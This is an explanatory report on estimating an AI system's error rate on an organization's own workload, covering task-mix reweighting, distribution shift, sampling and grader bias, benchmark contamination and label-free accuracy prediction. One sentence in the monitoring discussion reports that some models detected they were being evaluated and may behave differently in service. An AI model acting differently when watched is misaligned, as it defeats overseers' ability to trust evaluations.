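# Estimating an AI system's error rate on one organization's own workload

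## The error rate an organization needs to know

An AI system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. Language models are the programs that read and write text behind chatbots and automated assistants. Developers, vendors and researchers usually report these models' performance as accuracy, the share of outputs that are right. These scores typically come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a set way of marking the answers. But the deployer, the organization using the system, needs to know how often the system will be wrong on the letters, claims and records that its own customers and staff submit.

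Official US guidance already points deployers towards running their own tests. *Measure*, part of a risk-management playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that current AI systems transfer poorly outside the environment they were trained in and that "reliance on local evaluations will be necessary". In January 2026 NIST opened a draft guide to automated benchmark testing for comment, with deployers among its intended readers. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

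UPMC, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, and the firm KLAS Research surveyed more than two dozen health system leaders for an August 2026 report. 92% of the organizations evaluate outside vendors' AI tools before deployment, but their methods range from formal test protocols to small pilots, and only 44% have a dedicated platform or environment for testing.

### The workload and the weighted sum

The workload is all the tasks an organization gives the system in a stated period, in the proportions in which they occur. The local error rate is the share of these tasks on which the system's output is wrong by the organization's own standard.

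An error rate is defined only for a specified set of tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) defines a model's accuracy relative to a probability distribution over inputs, which specifies how often each input occurs. If that distribution changes, the model's accuracy can change even if its answer to every question stays the same.

Most workloads mix easy tasks with hard ones. Once the organization has sorted its tasks into kinds, the local error rate is a weighted sum:

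local error rate = sum over kinds of task of (share of workload) × (error rate on that kind)

Take an invented insurer whose AI system answers 20,000 customer questions a month.

| Kind of question | Share of workload | Questions a month | Error rate | Share × rate | Wrong answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine policy questions | 60% | 12,000 | 2% | 1.2% | 240 |
| Claims calculations | 25% | 5,000 | 6% | 1.5% | 300 |
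| Coverage disputes | 10% | 2,000 | 15% | 1.5% | 300 |
| Scanned or foreign-language documents | 5% | 1,000 | 30% | 1.5% | 300 |
| Whole workload | 100% | 20,000 | | 5.7% | 1,140 |

The local error rate is 5.7%. The insurer knows the share of each kind of question because it can count them in its own records. It doesn't know the true error rates shown in the table, and can learn them only by having qualified people check answers.

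Routine questions make up 60% of the workload but produce only 21% of the wrong answers, while scanned and foreign-language documents make up 5% and produce 26%. A manager who tried a few typical questions would therefore underestimate the error rate. A plain average of the four error rates is 13.25%, more than twice the true figure, because it gives the 1,000 scanned and foreign-language documents as much weight as the 12,000 routine questions.

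Every benchmark average also depends on how its parts are weighted. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) rescored language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans many academic subjects, under three weightings. One counted all subjects equally, another counted each in proportion to its number of questions, and the last doubled the weight of 23 quantitative and scientific subjects. The models' scores changed with the weighting, but their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking helps an insurer choose between two systems, but it is little help in deciding whether answers can be sent out unchecked, because that depends on how often the system is wrong.

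*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) similarly treats the customer-support conversations of one period as a finite population. It divides them into groups of known size and aims to estimate the average grade in each group over every conversation, including those that nobody has graded. Defined this way, the true error rate for the month is the share of its answers that were wrong, 1,140 out of 20,000, and involves no assumption about hypothetical customers. Applying March's rate to April means assuming that the questions and the system have stayed much the same. Before launch, the insurer has to assume more, because it can only run the system on questions that customers once asked its staff and expect later questions to resemble them.

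### Benchmark accuracy, generalized accuracy and local accuracy

A benchmark score can stand for either of two quantities, and NIST gave them separate names in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

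Suppose a system gets 170 of 200 questions right. Its accuracy on those 200 questions is 85%, and the only uncertainty is whether it would give the same answers on another run. But 85% is only an estimate of its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all questions of that sort, because a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different score. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of the work, explains that the margin of uncertainty is wider for generalized accuracy for this reason.

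*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treated test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" before NIST introduced its terms. Under Keller and colleagues' distinction, an evaluator must state which of the two quantities a score is meant to estimate.

A deployer needs to know the system's accuracy on its own workload, which neither of NIST's two quantities measures. Generalized accuracy is accuracy on the population of questions like the benchmark's. The insurer's questions come from its own customers, who ask about its own policies, attach photographs of forms and leave out facts that matter. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) formalizes this difference by defining one distribution of prompts and responses for the benchmark and another for the place of deployment. Any difference between the tasks behind a published score and the tasks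 in the workload is called distribution shift.

If a vendor's benchmark held only questions like the insurer's routine ones, the system's benchmark error and generalized error would both be near 2%. A benchmark with ten times as many such questions would estimate that 2% more precisely, but the system's error rate on the insurer's own workload would still be 5.7%.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* cites a 2026 medical experiment by Bean and colleagues in which language models reached 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. According to Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the experiment gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 participants, and those helped by a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources.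 Some users gave the model incomplete information, the models misinterpreted some of what they received, and users did not consistently follow relevant recommendations.

The 95% figure measures the models' answers on their own, while the 34% figure measures what people concluded with a model's help. The experiment changed what it counted as well as the conditions, so harder questions alone don't explain the drop. A deployer also has to choose what to count. An insurer, for example, could count wrong answers or customers who end up misinformed, and a published score for wrong answers is weak evidence about how many customers will be misinformed.

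Mukundan and colleagues use the established term "external validity" for what is missing, which is a reason to believe that evidence from one setting holds in another. They say that neither the size nor the demographic balance of a dataset can provide that reason. They also doubt that every use of a language model has a workload in the statistical sense. In open-ended conversation, what a person types next depends on the model's last reply and on the design of the interface. An evaluator can write down a probability distribution over inputs, but doing so does not show that future conversations will follow it.

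They do accept that a bounded workflow may support a defensible distribution. The insurer's queue looks like such a workflow, with a limited range of subjects and records of past questions. A firm whose staff use a general assistant for whatever comes up may have to settle for testing particular scenarios, which supports only narrower claims.

### Random error and bias

If people checked all 20,000 answers, the insurer would know its local error rate exactly but would have little reason to use the system. So it checks a sample, whose error rate can differ from the true one because of random error, bias, or both.

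Random error arises because chance decides which cases are in the sample, and it shrinks as the insurer checks more cases. If the insurer picks 100 of the month's questions at random, it should expect five or six wrong answers, but about 95 of every 100 such samples would contain 2 to 10, an error rate of 2% to 10%. In a random sample of 2,000, the error rate would usually be between 4.7% and 6.7%.

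A confidence interval expresses the size of the random error. It is a range computed from the sample. If the sampling were repeated many times, a stated share of the resulting intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true rate. The 95% describes the procedure because the month's true rate is fixed, and any one interval either contains it or doesn't. A range from 0% to 100% would always contain the true rate, so Kawano and colleagues also ask that a valid interval be as narrow as possible.

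Bias is an error in one direction that remains however many cases the insurer checks. It can come from which cases people test, how they mark them and when they do so.

How an organization chooses cases can bias the error rate it measures. If supervisors check the answers that come to their attention, wrong answers may reach them twice as often as right ones because customers complain. Out of 1,000 answers, the 57 wrong ones would then count as 114, against 943 right ones, and the measured error rate would settle near 10.8%. With 2,000 cases, the insurer would get a narrow interval around 10.8% that excludes the true 5.7%. The choice of cases can just as easily make the measured rate too low. A test that omitted scanned and foreign-language documents because they were awkward to load would settle near 4.4%.

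Kawano and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models in which users rated every response for satisfaction from 1 to 100, so the researchers could compare any sample with the full data. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the ones they had chosen, then analysed them as if the draw had been random. Users had rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1, so the samples made the models look worse than they were. Over 100 repetitions, larger samples did not remove the bias, and the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. This happened even though the correlation between a response's rating and its chance of selection was only about 0.03 in the smaller samples. The researchers cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's warning that more data can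 make people surer of a wrong conclusion.

Nobody can detect this fault from the checked cases alone, because they contain no information about the unchecked ones. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Cases chosen because of complaints, flags or reviewers' hunches rarely form such a sample.

Marking also introduces bias. Many evaluators use a model grader, a second language model that marks the first one's outputs, and graders differ in strictness. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model graders judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall score, while the wording of the grading prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing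 classes the differences between graders as variance, since another evaluator might have picked a different grader. But if an insurer picks one grader and keeps it, that grader's strictness or leniency biases the insurer's estimates in the same direction each time. Testing more cases does not remove this bias. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew. Human markers who share a mistaken reading of a policy would produce the same kind of error.

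The error rate also depends on when it is measured. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that most pre-launch tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service. It concludes that measurement has to continue after launch. The insurer also has more ordinary reasons to keep measuring. Questions collected in spring include few about autumn's storm claims, a change in the mix of questions can change the total even if all four error rates stay the same, and the vendor may replace the model in the meantime. A larger spring sample would give a more precise estimate of the spring error rate but would not show how the autumn rate differs.

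## How a published error rate changes on local tasks

Suppose the insurer's vendor publishes an error rate of 2.4%. The insurer has 20,000 questions a month, so it expects 480 wrong answers. It gets 1,140, because its local error rate is 5.7%. The vendor may have reported its rate honestly. Routine policy questions made up 90% of its benchmark, and the system got 2% of them wrong. Claims calculations made up the other 10%, and the system got 6% of them wrong. The overall error rate on the benchmark was therefore 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%.

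An organization's error rate can differ from the published one for several reasons. The local workload may have the same kinds of task in different proportions, include kinds that the benchmark left out, or contain harder cases of each kind. The organization may have a stricter standard of correctness, or run the model with different instructions and data than the vendor did. The published error rate may also be too low because the test questions were in the model's training data. Arithmetic alone can correct only for the difference in proportions.

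### A different mix of the same tasks

The insurer receives 12,000 routine questions and 5,000 claims calculations a month. Among those 17,000 questions, 70.6% are routine and 29.4% are claims calculations. Reweighting keeps the benchmark's error rate for each kind of task and replaces the benchmark's proportions with the local ones:

70.6% × 2% + 29.4% × 6% = 3.2%

This matches the 540 wrong answers the system gives to those 17,000 questions. The insurer can do the calculation before checking any answers.

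But reweighting requires the vendor to publish an error rate for each kind of question. An overall rate of 2.4% would also fit a system that got every routine question right and 24% of the claims calculations wrong, and its reweighted rate would be 7.1%. If all the errors were instead on routine questions, the reweighted rate would be 1.9%. Reweighting also assumes that the insurer's claims calculations are about as hard as the benchmark's.

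### Tasks the benchmark left out

The rest of the increase, from 3.2% to 5.7%, comes from coverage disputes and from scanned or foreign-language documents. Together they make up 3,000 questions a month, and the system gets 600 (20%) of them wrong. Reweighting cannot account for these errors because the benchmark has no error rate for either kind of question.

Without information about those 3,000 questions, the system could get anywhere from none to all of them wrong, so its local error rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 17.7%. Using 3.2% for the whole workload assumes that coverage disputes and scanned documents are no harder than the rest. To narrow the range without that assumption, the insurer has to check some answers of the missing kinds or predict the errors from unlabelled cases, which requires other assumptions.

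### One sepsis model at four US health systems

Hospitals have measured several of these effects on a single product, the Epic Sepsis Model. The model, sold by the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using data from the period just after each system had switched it on.

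The main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen encounter with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four health systems got 0.82 to 0.92. The AUC was slightly below Epic's range at the University of Michigan and above it at Emory and MetroHealth, so a local result can be better or worse than the published one.

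How far a nurse can trust an alert depends on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, which the AUC doesn't measure. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis encounters. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Encounters without sepsis that raised no alert | Alerts that were right |
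|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without (measured by AUC) at MetroHealth, yet its alerts were right less often there than in Oregon because prevalence, the share of encounters that involve sepsis, was lower. Of 10,000 encounters at MetroHealth, 180 involve sepsis, and the model catches 108 of them. It also raises false alerts on 4% of the other 9,820, or about 393. So about 22% of alerts are right, close to the measured 20% (the difference comes from rounding).

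Now give MetroHealth Oregon's prevalence and leave the model alone. Of 10,000 encounters, 640 involve sepsis and the model catches 384. False alerts fall slightly, to about 374, because fewer patients are free of sepsis. About 51% of alerts would then be right. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis encounters that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other encounters that it does not flag. The formula reweights these two kinds of encounter. A hospital that knows its own sepsis prevalence can therefore correct a vendor's positive predictive value, if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at that hospital.

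Specificity ranged from 83% to 96% across these four health systems when sensitivity was fixed at 60%, even though every site had first tuned the sepsis model on its own past patients. The model did worse at the two sites that were each a single specialist referral centre, where patients tend to be sicker and sepsis tends to start later. Wong and colleagues think the model probably detects infections that patients already have on arrival more easily than infections that begin in hospital.

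The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if no count is available. This removed 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The figures would also change if the study counted each 15-minute score instead of each encounter.

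Four sites are too few to show how widely results vary across hospitals. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies of various sepsis models and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933. That interval describes the average across settings. Their prediction interval, which estimates the AUC of a comparable model in one new setting, ran from 0.660 to 0.983, so a hospital that relied only on the confidence interval would be far too confident about its own result. Most of the studies analyzed past records. Several also reused the same public datasets, so even the wider interval is based on fewer than 34 independent groups of patients.

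### Harder and messier cases

Tasks with the same name can differ greatly in difficulty. The clearest example comes from data processing at SAP, a German company whose software runs other companies' accounts, orders and stock. In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a given bank payment paid a given invoice. They used 2,000 such pairs, modelled on real company records, and made the task harder in steps.

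In the easiest version, each payment matched one invoice, and the names, amounts and reference numbers agreed exactly. Next the researchers added the sort of mistakes customers make, such as a missing digit in a reference number. Then they focused on invoices paid in instalments and payments that covered several invoices. Last, they spread each invoice over several linked tables, as SAP's software does. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

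| Version of the task | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| With data errors | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| With multiple matches | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| With several tables | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

All four models date from 2024 and current ones would probably do better, so the pattern is more useful than the scores themselves. The models had nearly identical, nearly perfect scores on clean pairs. A benchmark built from clean pairs would therefore not have shown that small changes could sharply lower scores. When the researchers varied only the customer's name, for instance by shortening "Kim & Lee Technologies" to "KL Technologies", GPT-4o-Mini's score fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

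In the step with multiple matches, the models' scores fell because they missed real matches; they almost never claimed false ones. A company using them would have had few wrong bookings to undo, but its staff would have had to find the missed matches by hand.

Bodensohn and colleagues also tested models on real customer data, asking them to label each column of a table with the type of information it held. GPT-4o scored 0.91 on a public collection of sports tables but 0.25 on SAP customer tables with a similar number of possible labels. Its score fell to 0.10 when it had to choose from all 5,089 labels that the SAP system uses, and to 0.03 on columns that the customers had defined themselves. In the SAP tables, 43% of cells were empty, compared with 12% or less in the public collections, and many column names were abbreviations that meant little to an outsider.

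Private data doesn't always produce so large a drop. In *Mind the Data Gap*, Kayali, Tatbul and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test of the same kind of task on Goby, a collection of 1,187 tables from an event-marketing business. The language-model method scored 0.89 on a public collection and 0.71 on Goby, a drop of 0.18, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o. The models are now long outdated, but the contrast is still informative. Goby's tables describe concerts and other public events, with addresses and opening hours that anyone would recognize, while SAP's tables are full of internal codes. This difference in content may matter more than whether the tables are private.

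For the insurer, the equivalent of a clean pair is a claims calculation that states every amount and date, but the insurer's customers leave out the accident date or attach conflicting repair bills. If the vendor's benchmark contained only clean calculations, its 6% error rate would be too low for the insurer's calculations, and the reweighted 3.2% would also be too low. Splitting claims calculations into clean and messy ones would help only if the vendor had tested both.

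### A different standard of correctness

The same answer can be right for one organization and wrong for another. In column labelling, a person might accept "place of birth" where the approved list contains "birthplace", but a program that expects an approved label can't use that answer. *LakeHopper* (2026) measured how often models gave labels outside the approved list. GPT-5.1 did so for 14.3% of columns in one public collection and 2.7% in another. An evaluator who marked by meaning would count some of those labels as correct, while a company feeding them straight into a database would count them all as failures.

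More lenient marking can also make the gap between public and local scores appear to close. After their first test, Kayali and colleagues arranged Goby's labels in a hierarchy and showed it to the model. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.85, close to the public score of 0.89. But they had also begun to accept some near misses, such as a neighbouring label under the same heading. Part of the rise may therefore come from the more lenient marking, and the published scores do not show how much.

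If the vendor's markers accepted half of the answers that the insurer calls wrong, the vendor would report an error rate of 1.2% instead of 2.4% for the same answers. Reading the vendor's marking rules takes little time and can reveal such a difference, but measuring it requires re-marking the answers.

### A different system around the model

A deployer usually writes instructions for the model and may connect it to a search function, a company database or other software. Each of these additions can raise or lower the error rate.

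Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026), in *TILES*, measured how much a company's own documents improve a model's answers. They wrote 42 tasks based on moving a business to a new version of its SAP software and gave them to five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Each model answered first from the task alone, then with the 25 best-matching passages from a knowledge base prepared for that business, a technique called retrieval. Graders scored each answer by the share of required points it contained. The average score rose from 58.3% to 87.2% with retrieval.

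The researchers had sorted the tasks by where a model could find the answer, and this shows what caused the rise:

- On 14 tasks the answer existed only in the customer's systems. Models working alone scored about 23%, and retrieval added 64.3 points.
- On 17 tasks public documentation held the answer, and retrieval added 18.1 points.
- On 11 tasks the question itself contained everything needed. Models already scored about 96%, and retrieval added 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

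If the graders had preferred longer answers, the scores on those 11 tasks should have risen too. The models had lacked facts that nobody outside the company could know. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of material number 1000023, which may mean a turbine at one company and a cardboard box at another.

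A published score for a model without retrieval can therefore understate how well a system performs when it can look up company facts. But retrieval sometimes lowered scores. On the six tasks about manufacturing data, Opus 4.8's score fell from 98.8% to 90.8%, possibly because the extra passages made it less likely to use what it had learned in training.

The system's connections to the knowledge base also need to work. Sriram and colleagues tested an agent, a model that searches in several steps, which looked through one section of the knowledge base at a time. On three tasks, every model scored far lower with the agent than with the simple search, because the agent looked in the wrong section or found an irrelevant document first. Repairs that left the models unchanged raised the scores on two of these tasks from about 17% and 50% to between 95% and 100%, and on the third from about 6%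 to about 72%. The researchers included the repaired runs in the agent's average of 84.9%, so that figure benefits from fixes they made after seeing the test results. An organization that tunes a system on its own test set risks inflating its score in the same way.

The study covers one customer, and the company that wrote the tests also built the system. The knowledge base was carefully edited, so searching an ordinary company's shared folders might help less.

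Supplying the right documents doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Bodensohn and colleagues asked models to write 200 database queries in SIGNAL, an SAP language that differs slightly from the much more common SQL. GPT-4o got 7% right with a short instruction and 27% with three examples, while the leading systems on two public SQL benchmarks scored 87% and 76%. Adding the full documentation lowered GPT-4o's score to 20%. The model kept using SQL grammar even when the instructions ruled it out. Newer models may follow such documentation better, but the insurer could have the same problem if its policies define "flood" or "total loss" differently from most others.

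Specialist products need local tests as much as general models do. Kayali and colleagues cite an earlier test in which AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were only 40% to 65% accurate. A law firm that had relied on the vendors' long experience with legal texts would have expected far fewer errors. The test is at least two years old, so it is weak evidence about the versions on sale today.

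### Test questions that leaked into training

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model can then recall an answer without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes the published error rate too low. Suppose a model would get 10% of new questions wrong, but 30% of the benchmark's questions were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its measured error rate is 7%. The insurer's customers send new questions, so the model gets 10% of them wrong.

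Some benchmark builders guard against this by keeping some questions secret. If the secret questions come from the same pool as the public ones, leakage of the public questions should show up as a lower score on the secret ones. For *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) collected 21,805 multiple-choice questions from Greek school, university and professional exams, published 16,857 and held back 4,948. Across more than 80 models, the correlation between average scores on the public and secret questions was above 0.998, where 1 would be an exact straight-line relationship.

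The scores agree so closely because the researchers held back about 23% of each subject, so both sets have nearly the same mix of subjects and the same sources, format and marking. Apart from chance, only leakage could make the scores differ. The correlation is also high because the models vary widely, from around 30%, barely better than guessing, to 93%. Differences of a few points on individual models hardly lower it.

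This agreement doesn't settle whether the questions leaked. A constant shift doesn't change a correlation, so the correlation would be just as high if every model scored five points lower on the secret questions. The researchers gathered all the questions from publicly available exam sites, so a model that had read those exams in training would have an advantage on both sets. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot rule out overlap with the training data. A Greek bank could not use the correlation to judge how well a model would answer its customers' letters, because the letters did not come from the same pool as the exams.

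An organization's own records offer better protection against a model having seen the answers in training. The correct answers to 14 of the tasks in *TILES* existed only inside one customer's systems, so no developer could have collected them from the public internet. The insurer's past questions are similarly safe as long as it has never published them or let a vendor train on them.

### Whether rankings carry over when error rates do not

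A buyer choosing between two systems may need only their ranking, which can stay the same even when every score changes, as happened when researchers reweighted MMLU. In *TILES*, retrieval raised the five models' scores by 24 to 38 points without changing their order. But the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 22.2 points to 8.4, so the choice of model mattered less than the scores without retrieval suggested.

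Rankings carry over when new conditions affect all the systems in much the same way, but they can reverse when the systems have different strengths. Suppose a rival vendor offers the insurer a system that gets 1.5% of routine questions and 5% of claims calculations wrong. On the 90/10 benchmark its error rate is 1.85%, better than the first system's 2.4%. But it also gets 25% of coverage disputes and 50% of scanned or foreign-language documents wrong. Its local error rate is then 7.15%, or 1,430 wrong answers a month, compared with 5.7% and 1,140 for the first system. If the insurer chose by the benchmark, it would buy the worse system, and reweighting the results for the two tested kinds would not reveal the mistake.

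Kim and colleagues at SAP found this kind of reversal in real data when they compared models that predict a missing value in a table, such as a delivery category or a quantity. They ran the models on 260 public tasks and on EGI-Bench, a set of 557 tasks they built from business data held by SAP. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 were among the leading models on the public tasks, but on SAP's tasks they did worse than an untuned random forest, a method decades older.

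The researchers point to differences in the data. SAP's tables contained far more text and codes, more repetition, more change over time and categories of more uneven size. Models built mainly for numbers lost their advantage on these tables. ConTextTab, designed to handle text, did well on SAP's tasks and slightly less well on the public ones. One of the researchers had helped develop ConTextTab. They also ran every model with its default data preparation, which may have favoured some models. AutoGluon, which prepares data carefully and uses more than one type of model, kept roughly the same rank in both collections.

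There is less evidence for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with the help of other software. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a benchmark by its predictive validity, the correlation between systems' ranks on the tasks tested and on new tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that one order gives no information about the other. The paper cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks by Bandel and colleagues, in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A buyer could use one benchmark to shortlist systems for another kind of work if the correlation were 0.85, but at 0.32 the shortlist would be little better than a random one.

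General knowledge tests seem to be an even poorer guide to work of this kind. *APTBench* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems with their scores on agent tasks such as repairing software and serving customers. Most of the correlations were weak and negative. This doesn't mean that knowledge makes an agent worse, since correlations depend on which models are included, and similarly strong models differ too little for any test to separate them well.

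A 2025 competition tested more directly whether rankings on public tasks carry over to hidden tasks in the same field. Teams entered agents that planned and carried out industrial maintenance work, and saw their scores on the public tasks before the organizers ran the hidden ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports 149 registered teams and 300 attempted submissions. For carrying out tasks, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, so the public ranking was not a useful guide to the hidden one. But the comparison covered only 13 teams, and Patel and colleagues put the 95% interval at roughly −0.64 to +0.45. A moderate positive relationship is still possible, and they treat the result as only suggestive.

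For planning, 20 teams had scores on both the public and hidden tasks. The correlation between the two was 0.69, so teams that did better on the public tasks also tended to do better on the hidden ones. But their average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. The teams may have tuned their agents to the public tasks, or the hidden tasks may have been harder. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so the public ranking could not separate many of them.

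A public ranking therefore helps the insurer most in ruling out systems that do badly on every test. To choose between two systems with benchmark error rates of 1.85% and 2.4%, the insurer needs to know how well each handles coverage disputes and scanned documents, which neither published score measures.

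## Predicting local error without labelled local cases

To measure the system's local error rate, the insurer needs human labels, each a qualified person's verdict on whether an answer is right. The insurer can easily export a month's 20,000 questions and answers, but each label takes staff time. It could save staff time by predicting the error rate from labelled cases that already exist elsewhere, such as the vendor's benchmark, together with unlabelled local questions and the system's answers to them.

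Researchers have tried to do this by reweighting the outside cases, by using the model's own confidence, and by counting disagreements between models.

### Reweighting outside cases

Importance weighting counts each labelled outside case more or less heavily, depending on how common that sort of input is locally:

weight of an input = (its local frequency) / (its outside frequency)

estimated local error rate = average over outside cases of weight × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right)

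The earlier correction from 2.4% to 3.2% used importance weighting with only two types of input. Suppose the vendor releases 1,000 marked cases, with 18 errors on 900 routine questions and 6 errors on 100 claims calculations. Each routine question has a weight of 70.6/90 = 0.784, and each claims calculation has a weight of 29.4/10 = 2.94. The weighted errors add up to 18 × 0.784 + 6 × 2.94 = 31.8 per 1,000 cases, or 3.2%.

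The weights can also depend on finer details, such as a question's length or whether the accident date is missing. But large weights make the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. One more error in a claims calculation in the vendor's sample would raise the estimate by 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for one more error in a routine answer.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which this works. Every sort of input in the workload must also occur among the outside cases, so the method can't cover the insurer's scanned documents. The relation between inputs and right answers must also be the same in both places, so that a fixed system has the same chance of error on a given input. A stricter local standard of correctness breaks this condition, even if the questions are identical.

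### Reading accuracy off the model's confidence

A classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, gives each label a probability. A language model does the same for each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy from these probabilities is to average its confidence across cases. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. But a model calibrated on outside cases is often poorly calibrated on new ones.

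Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not need confidence to equal accuracy. The insurer would apply it like this:

1. Run the system on the vendor's 1,000 marked cases and record its confidence in each answer. It gets 976 right and 24 wrong.
2. Choose a threshold so that 976 answers have confidence above it and 24 below.
3. Run the system on the 20,000 local questions and count the answers above the same threshold. If there are 19,100, the estimated accuracy is 95.5% and the estimated error rate 4.5%.

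The 24 answers below the threshold may not be the 24 wrong ones, because some wrong answers will have confidence above the threshold and some right ones below it. ATC's estimate is accurate only if these two groups are equally large, both in the vendor's cases and in the workload. In this example, 1,140 answers in the workload are wrong but only 900 fall below the threshold. The workload therefore has 240 more wrong answers above the threshold than right answers below it, and ATC underestimates the error rate.

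Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. With its best-performing confidence score, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points on most collections, and it was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It did worse when the new data contained subgroups that were absent from training, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognize others. On four collections of this kind, its estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points for familiar subgroups. The insurer could have the same problem if its workload includes a kind of question missing from the vendor's benchmark.

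ATC can also fail in a simple artificial task where one feature always indicates the right label and another usually does. It still estimates accuracy correctly if the less reliable feature becomes more or less reliable, but it overestimates accuracy if the values of the reliable feature move closer to the boundary between the two labels.

Accuracy predictions have been further off in recent tests on language models than in most tests on classifiers. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) ran nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. They used up to four benchmarks as the labelled outside cases and predicted accuracy on the others. They tried ATC with 17 confidence scores, many of them based on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Predictions were typically off by about 8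 points with the best score and about 20 with the worst.

They also trained a small classifier on several of these measures at once. Its accuracy depended heavily on the labelled benchmarks used to train it. With one easy and one very hard benchmark, its estimates were off by an average of 3 to 15 points across the nine models. With a single benchmark, they were typically off by 20 to 27 points.

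If an estimate of 5.7% could be off by 8 points, the insurer could not tell an excellent system from one that gets more than one answer in eight wrong. Such estimates might be more accurate for a system that is nearly always right, but the insurer would need labelled cases to find out.

Better calibration helps only partly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts confidence without using labels. When the test questions were in different languages from the calibration questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 points, compared with 14 for the models' raw probabilities. The method's statistical guarantee does not hold when the two sets of questions differ in this way.

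### Counting disagreements between models

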